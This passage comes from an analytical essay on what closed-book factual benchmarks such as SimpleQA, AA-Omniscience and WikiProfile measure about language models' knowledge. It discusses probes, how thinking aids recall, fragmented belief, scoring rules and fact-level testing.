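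Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report that such a control matters. In the usual setting, where a model writes an answer and a probe judges it, ten features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as internal probes did. For a cleaner test, they asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, though half of the conclusions did not follow.

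When one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, a probe scored the valid one higher 96 percent of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" was higher for the valid one 89 percent of the time. But the model favored "yes" so strongly that it gave that answer even to the conclusions it scored lowest. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. In a larger model, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

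This explains only part of the result in *Inside-Out*. A lean towards one answer does not change the order of the candidates, and $K_q$ measures only that order. The experiment also tested logic rather than stored facts. But in both studies, the results depended on how the model's outputs were read. Asking the models whether an answer was correct always ranked answers better than using the probability that they would produce it, and this accounts for much of Llama's small gap. The three output scores in *Inside-Out* may therefore underestimate what the outputs contain, and the 40 percent is best read as the gap between one trained probe and three untrained scores.

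### How thinking helps a model remember

A probe is unnecessary if the model can find the fact itself. WikiProfile's facts need no chain of reasoning, yet thinking let models trained to think recall 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. Thinking succeeded for at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might also help the model work out the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve the fact. More variety would make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight tries, but not more likely to be right almost every time. Models trained to think improved on both measures, so variety cannot be the main reason. The larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, more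 often gave at least one right answer but became less consistent.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why thinking helps a model recall facts. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised the share of right answers on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, close to the 27.9 percent the model achieved with its own thinking. Writing the words only once helped less. The repeated words contain no information about the answer, so the benefit must come from the extra computation the network does while reading them. Using more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

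The content of the thinking matters too, especially for answers that a model hardly ever gives. To measure this, they estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer has an independent probability $p$ of being right, this chance is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An answer with a probability of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of turning up at least once in 100 tries. Thinking improved the results up to 100 tries and in some cases nearly doubled them, so it helped the model reach answers that repeated sampling without thinking would almost never produce.

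They then took the facts the model had mentioned in its thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This helped much more than meaningless text of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model at first named Jitari Malla. With the earlier kings listed in the prompt, it correctly named Birendra. With filler in their place, it named the seventh king. They compare this to how thinking of one thing brings related things to a person's mind.

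The reminders in a model's thinking can also be false. When all of them were true, the model's final answer on SimpleQA Verified was right 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false reminders and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among answers to the same question.

Models may also be able to learn retrieval separately from the facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason do their best reasoning on recall questions only when a prompt tells them to think step by step. They do not need this prompt for mathematics. Further training that rewarded right answers taught them to recall more.

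### Whether recall after thinking is knowing

When someone with a name on the tip of their tongue says "don't tell me" and remembers it a minute later, we say they knew it all along. The models' successes look similar, since they occur mostly with facts the models had already encoded. The experiment with "Let me think." is the best evidence for this reading. The model received nothing it could have learned from, so whatever it used to answer was already in its weights.

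But someone who works out an answer may come to know it only then. Listing the first nine kings of Nepal makes it easier to find the tenth, and some of that help may come from counting rather than memory. Calderon and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out. There is also a practical objection, since 10 to 20 percent of the facts are available to the strongest models only with thinking, and a model writing a long biography may not stop to think before every date.

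The practical objection is about convenience more than knowledge. A historian who needs a minute to remember a date still knows it, even if the delay would be a nuisance in conversation. The worry about inference is more serious, but how much it matters depends on the fact. Nobody can deduce whom a stranger married or which record label signed a minor band. If a model gives the right answer to such a question nearly every time it thinks, it is hard to say what the historian has that the model lacks. If the right answer comes up once in a hundred tries, the model has some information about the fact, but neither it nor a user could tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

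### Knowing relative to a way of being asked

Robert Stalnaker suggested that one person can be in several belief states at once, with different states guiding what they do in different situations. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and Information Access* develops a version of this idea. If someone is stuck on a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in "mt" and a friend tells them "dreamt" is one, they might reply that they already knew that. On Elga and Rayo's account, solving the puzzle makes this information available for a new purpose without adding any new information.

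Elga and Rayo's example of Jack is very close to the reversal curse. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. If we say that Jack believes Ogden lives there, we seem to predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we seem to predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo think that any adequate description has to include what information is available to him for each way of being asked.

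This leaves open when we can simply say that someone knows a fact. David Lewis tentatively held that someone knows a fact if any one compartment of their mind does. By that rule, the strongest models know 95 to 98 percent of WikiProfile's facts, because seeing the original article counts as one way of being asked. Elga and Rayo reject the equivalent rule for belief. They would say that someone believes something if the information available to that person leads to enough of the behaviour people expect of a believer. This standard is closer to measuring the share of questions answered correctly than to requiring one correct answer, or four, as Calderon and colleagues do.

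The account also distinguishes stored facts that a model can use from those that only a researcher can find. An access table lists only situations in which the agent has to do something, which excludes having a probe attached. If a model can't give, recognise or act on an answer in any situation, then on this account it does not know the answer relative to any way of being asked, however well a probe ranks it. Elga and Rayo deliberately don't specify what mechanism makes information available, so the account applies as easily to a neural network as to a brain.

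The broad pattern in WikiProfile fits this picture well, because a model can often access the same fact when given the article or four options, but not from the reverse question alone. But adding more rows can make an access table fit any set of answers. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very specific rows explains little, and say the rows should be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. The WikiProfile results allow a rough test of whether rows as broad as "direct question" and "reverse question" are enough.

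The gap in recall between popular and rare facts was 21 points for Gemini 3 Pro, while the gap between directions of questioning was only 9 for GPT-5. A fact's popularity is unrelated to how the question is asked, so a table of questions does not explain why rare facts are missing from more of its rows. The obvious remedy is to say that some memories are stronger than others, and that harder questions need stronger memories.

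Strength might then seem to make the table unnecessary. If reverse questions were simply harder, a model that could answer one about a fact should nearly always be able to answer the direct question too. The published percentages for GPT-5 imply roughly the following pattern for the facts it had encoded, without thinking:

| | Passes reverse | Fails reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Passes direct | 65% | 18% |
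| Fails direct | 9% | 8% |

About 9 percent of the facts go against the expected order. Some may come from reverse questions with helpful clues, such as the word "famous" in the one about Oasis. But unless most of them do, strength alone doesn't explain the results, which also depend on which question is asked about which fact.

The same figures bear on whether direct and reverse answers have a common source. GPT-5 answered both kinds of question correctly for 65 percent of these facts. That is closer to the 61 percent or so expected if the answers were independent than to the roughly 74 percent expected if one depended almost entirely on the other. The connection would be stronger if the figures included facts that GPT-5 never encoded, because it would have failed both kinds of question about most of those. Still, once the model has encoded a fact, answering correctly in one direction is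 a poor guide to whether it can answer in the other. GPT-5 may name the club where a band first played but fail to name the band when asked which one played its first show there.

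## What a closed-book score measures

A closed-book benchmark would normally include only one of those two questions. GPT-5 would score a point for this fact if the benchmark asked for the club, but nothing if it asked for the band. Developers add up hundreds or thousands of such points and often present the total as a measure of how much a model knows.

### Current benchmarks and scores

SimpleQA set the pattern for most current tests. Wei and colleagues made it large enough that scores should change little between runs. In 2025, Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on a 1,000-question version, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 55.3 percent right. Models that could search got nearly everything right, so the answers can be found.

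FACTS Parametric, one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), takes its questions from subjects that many users have shown interest in. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data.

The most recent scores come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. By spring 2026, the company had recorded a net score of 33. The top score had reached 44 by October 2026, when the company removed the questions that had become too easy.

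| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus (just above 0) | Grok 4 |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | GPT-5.5 (57%) |
| Before the October 2026 revision | GPT-6 Astra (44) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) |
| 1 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) |

The same model never leads both columns. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. It declined or only partly answered the rest.

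The scoring rule also affects when a model should guess. Suppose a model answers $a$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right. SimpleQA's main score, the harmonic mean of $c/N$ and $c/a$, simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{N+a}.$$

One more answer raises $F$ if its chance of being right is greater than $F/2$. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an $F$ of 55.6 percent, so it would raise its score by answering whenever it was more than about 28 percent sure. The threshold is zero under plain accuracy, where any guess is worth making, and 50 percent under the net score.

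Claude Opus 4's rank on SimpleQA Verified depends on the scoring rule. It answered only 35.5 percent of the questions and got 54.1 percent of those right. It came seventh of the 13 models on $F$, but the same answers would put it ninth on accuracy and fourth on net score.

### The argument for reading the score as knowledge

Whichever rule a benchmark uses, treating its score as a measure of knowledge depends on four premises:

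1. A model that answers a question correctly is not guessing.
2. A model that answers one question about a fact without guessing knows the fact.
3. A model that answers wrongly does not know the fact.
4. A model with a higher average over the benchmark's questions knows more.

All of them can have exceptions without making the score useless. Its usefulness depends on how common the exceptions are and whether they affect some models more than others.

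### Right answers, guesses and confidence

A model can answer correctly by luck when the answer is a date, as it is for about a third of SimpleQA's questions. Suppose a model can tell from a footballer's career that he was born in one of ten years. If it guesses the birth years of 500 such footballers, it will get about 50 right. It would be odd to say that it knew those 50 birth years and not the other 450, since it arrived at all 500 answers the same way.

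A model's confidence might separate its guesses from its other answers. This requires the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. The larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The predictions partly worked on new kinds of question but were less well calibrated.

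Even perfect calibration doesn't turn accuracy into a count of known facts. Imagine two calibrated models that both score 50 percent:

- One is certain of half the answers and has no idea about the rest.
- The other has narrowed every question down to two equally likely answers.

The first knows half the facts, while the second arguably knows none of them. If the first declines every question it can't answer, its net score is 50. The second's expected net score is zero no matter how many questions it answers.

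The net score has its own problem because it combines what a model has retained with how well it judges when to answer. Carbon leads Fable on this combined measure. To match Fable's accuracy, Carbon would have to correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it left unanswered or only partly answered, which is quite possible for a model forced to answer. So the published figures don't show which model has retained more.

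A low rate of wrong answers is even less informative by itself. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't right, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Before the October revision, the model with the lowest rate (1 percent) was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It presumably declined almost everything it couldn't answer.

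How often a model declines also depends on how the tester runs the test. GPT-4o declined 55.8 percent of the SimpleQA questions that Faghih and colleagues gave it, but only 3 percent of those in SimpleQA Verified. The question sets differ somewhat, but most of the gap in refusals probably comes from the instructions or the version of GPT-4o. A score that counts those refusals as ignorance will be too low for any model that declines questions whose answers it has retained.

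Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring teaches models to guess, because a guess can gain a point and "I don't know" never can. They suggest telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. Running a benchmark at several values of $t$ would show how many right answers a model still gives as the penalty for an error rises.

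A right answer given with doubt can still deserve credit. Haas and colleagues tell their grader to accept the names of Barack Obama's daughters even if the model adds that it isn't sure and would have to check. A response that lists several possible pairs of names without choosing one counts as not attempted. This distinction seems right, because Radford's examinee also doubted answers that he had evidently retained.

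A model can express doubt about an answer it gives every time, or confidence in one it gives one time in ten. Wu and colleagues found that stated confidence was useless for identifying right answers on SimpleQA Verified, which suggests that this mismatch is common. Repeating the question is a better check. If the right answer comes back nearly every time, it should count as knowledge, whatever confidence the model states. If it comes back once in ten tries, counting it would credit the model for an answer that just happened to come up.

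### One question for each fact

Suppose a tester writes four questions about each of 100 facts, and a model gets each of the four right for 80 facts, but not necessarily the same 80. The model would score 80 percent on a benchmark that used any one of the four. The share of facts for which it gets all four right could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

| Pattern of failures | Facts with all four right |
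|---|---|
| The same 20 facts fail every question | 80 |
| Failures are independent | 41 |
| No fact fails more than one question | 20 |

In general, with $n$ questions per fact and a score of $p$ on each, the share $K$ of facts with every question right satisfies

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-n(1-p)\bigr)\;\le\;K\;\le\;p.$$

The range gets wider as the score falls. At 75 percent, the share of facts with all four right can be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent. If knowing a fact means getting all four right, a model that scores 75 percent could know many more facts than one that scores 80 percent.

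For rewordings, the true figure is closer to the top of the range than it would be if a model's answers to different wordings were independent. In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4 percent across the wordings of SimpleQA questions and got 25.0 percent of the questions right in every wording. If its answers had been independent, it would have got only 2 percent right in all of even four wordings. But GPT-5's results on direct and reverse questions were close to independent, at least among the facts it had encoded, so a single direct question is a much worse guide to whether a model can answer the reverse question.

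Models also differ in how often they still answer correctly when a question is reworded. When GPT-4.1 answered a SimpleQA question correctly in its original wording, it also answered correctly in every other wording about 65 percent of the time. The figures were about 54 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, 38 percent for GPT-4o and 23 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's figure is low partly because it declined many of the reworded questions. Even so, a correct answer on the original benchmark is weaker evidence of knowledge for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.1.

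### Why one question is often enough for people

Examiners also ask one question per fact, and few people complain, because examiners know a good deal about how people go wrong. A pupil who hasn't learned where Dante was born will leave the question blank, confuse his birthplace with the city where he died, or guess. A pupil who writes "Florence" without guessing will almost certainly write it again if the question ends with an exclamation mark. But when Heinzerling and Inui made this change with a model they had trained on 100,000 birthplaces, it stopped giving the right answer for some of them.

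Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) made this argument about concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, such as what counts as a haiku, and let $F_h$ be the set of all the interpretations that people might have, including the mistaken ones. A small set of questions $S$ is enough to test a person if

$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

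Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way would get at least one question in $S$ wrong. If a model can misunderstand it in ways that no person would, answering every question correctly doesn't show that the model understands the concept. The researchers call correct answers without real understanding "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

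"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time, but often failed to recognise examples of them, produce examples or edit a text to fit them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

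Critics have pointed out that students also recite definitions they can't apply, and that most of the models tested answered without reasoning first. The point about students is a good one, since no careful teacher would test a concept by asking only for its definition. That is a reason not to use definitions as the test, but tests designed around human mistakes may still miss a model's. Some of the failures may also reflect a missing skill. A model processes text as tokens, without sound, so it may understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one.

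The argument carries over to single facts quite well, because a fact has fewer parts to misunderstand than a concept. People who can name the composer of a piece are occasionally slow to name the piece when given the composer, but a model that can do one may have no tendency to do the other. Until researchers know what patterns models' failures follow, a test has to cover each kind of question separately. They might eventually find a small set of questions that is enough for models, as examiners have for people, though it would probably be a different set.

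### Rewording an academic test

A model may also have learned the MMLU questions themselves, which have been online for years. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of them. For 13.8 percent, they found pages that contained the right answer and much of the question's wording.

They then took about 100 other questions in six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One reworded the question, and the other referred to the main person or thing through something associated with it. If a model had only learned to recognise the original questions, its accuracy should fall on the new versions.

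| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The average score fell from 61.5 percent to 56.4 percent on reworded questions and to 54.5 percent on indirect ones. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each.

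Several problems weaken this evidence. The paper's results by model show a 7-point fall, but its results by subject show a fall of 11.5 points for what should be the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2 percent on the original questions, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. That is hard to believe of a capable model, and the scoring may have recorded its answers incorrectly. GPT-4o, the one model that wrote the new versions, did nearly nine points better on them. An indirect question also adds a step, because the model has to work out who or what it refers to, so a fall there could be a failure to combine facts, as with two-hop questions.

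The drops in score for Qwen and Llama are more persuasive because they are about as large for plain rewording as for indirect questions. Each is roughly 13 or 14 questions out of 100, too many to dismiss as noise, though a few bad rewordings could account for part of it.

In a separate experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar tested more directly whether models had memorised questions. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was right and asked it to write the missing one. On average, the models reproduced the exact hidden option 14.2 percent of the time. Some options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series, but the right answer seldom reveals the exact wording of a wrong one. So the models had probably seen at least some of these questions before.

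### What a wrong answer shows

A wrong answer from one of the strongest models is poor evidence of ignorance, because these models had stored most of the WikiProfile facts they got wrong. It is debatable whether a model knows a fact that it has stored but can't recall, but if it answers a slightly different question correctly, "doesn't know" is at best an incomplete description.

The answer key can also be wrong. After Haas and colleagues had cut SimpleQA to 1,218 questions, they checked the answers against other sources and removed another 145, or 12 percent, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The rate in the full benchmark may be lower, because they had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong. A well-informed model will usually be marked wrong when the key is wrong, so selecting for difficulty tends to collect bad questions unless someone checks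 them afterwards.

Grading also causes some errors. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the answer key gives 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, and the original grader marked it wrong, although it was off by only 46. Haas and colleagues now accept a range of answers to such questions.

### Whether the average ranks models correctly

Benchmark designers choose hard questions, so a score means little by itself. A score of 55 percent on SimpleQA Verified is not an estimate of the share of all facts the model knows. But a hard test could still rank models correctly by how much they know.

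The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. On the resulting set, GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. If related models have similar gaps in knowledge, such a filter will lower scores more for models related to those used to build it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also used a Gemini model.

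The best way to test the ranking is to compare it with one based on a stricter criterion. Five models appear in both the SimpleQA Verified results and those of Calderon and colleagues, who required a model to answer all four of their questions about a fact correctly.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified, accuracy | WikiProfile, all four right without thinking | WikiProfile, all four right with or without thinking |
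|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 43.8% | 67.3% |

Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified puts nine of the ten pairs formed by the five models in the same order as the stricter criterion without thinking, and eight when thinking is allowed. The sizes of the gaps agree less well. GPT-4.1 is 15 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in accuracy but almost level with it on facts known without thinking. GPT-5 mini looks far worse on SimpleQA Verified partly because it gave no definite answer to 60 percent of the questions. The two tests also cover different facts, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to strictness.

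Faghih and colleagues' data avoid that problem, because both criteria use the same questions. For 19 models or versions of models, with and without thinking, they report accuracy on the original TruthfulQA questions and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. Only three of the 171 pairs change order, two near the top and one further down. GPT-4.1 came second on the original wording but fourth when every wording had to be right, behind three Qwen 3 models with thinking, two of which it had previously beaten. (The thinking models' results cover fewer questions, so this comparison isn't exact.) On SimpleQA, GPT-4o led GPT-4.1-mini by 19.8 to 15.7 percent on the original wording, but trailed it by 7.6 to 8.4 percent when every wording had to be right. GPT-4o's four-point lead had disappeared, though GPT-4.1-mini's lead is small enough to be chance.

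The plain score ranks models much as the stricter criteria do when their scores are far apart. Scores on TruthfulQA ranged from 17 to 82 percent, and almost any reasonable measure would separate models that far apart. Buyers and developers more often want to compare two leading models a few points apart, and their order can depend on whether they reason before answering and how readily they decline to answer.

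### The case for the plain score

The obvious argument for the plain score is that it takes little work. A tester can run SimpleQA Verified with 1,000 short answers and immediately compare the score with other models' scores.

A model's closed-book score also closely predicts its score on similar questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the others private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This close match also suggests that the models had not simply memorised the published questions, since they would then have done worse on the private ones.

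A closed-book score is enough for many users, such as those who mostly ask direct questions about well-documented subjects. They want to know how often the answers will be right, and don't need to decide whether the model has knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl would regard this as a test that needs no construct, because the score predicts the behaviour these users care about. The prediction gets worse the more their questions differ from the benchmark's, which are harder than most.

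### What a fact-level report would add and cost

A report on facts would score each of the four relations separately and count refusals, to show where a model fails. The larger models in Calderon and colleagues' study failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 percent of the unknown facts, and failed in both directions for another 15 to 30 percent. A reader who thinks knowing a fact doesn't require answering in reverse could leave out the reverse questions and get a different total from the same data.

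Profiling a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500. It takes 344,000 answers, from 2,150 facts with ten questions each, eight tries per question and two thinking settings. A smaller version would be enough for many purposes. Testing 300 facts with four questions each and eight tries per question, without thinking, would take 9,600 answers and cost perhaps $15 at the same average price. It would estimate the share of facts the model knows to within about six percentage points. That is too rough to separate close rivals, but enough to tell whether a model that scores 80 percent is nearer to 20 or 80 percent on the stricter criterion.

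Writing the questions is the harder part. Calderon and colleagues began with 5,000 candidate facts and kept 2,150, mostly because a question was ambiguous, trivial or impossible to reverse. Their questions also don't cover inference or irrelevant or contradictory text, and covering these would take more writing and more controls. But this work is needed only once for each set of facts, and anyone already running a closed-book benchmark could start by adding rewordings and reversals to a random sample of its questions.
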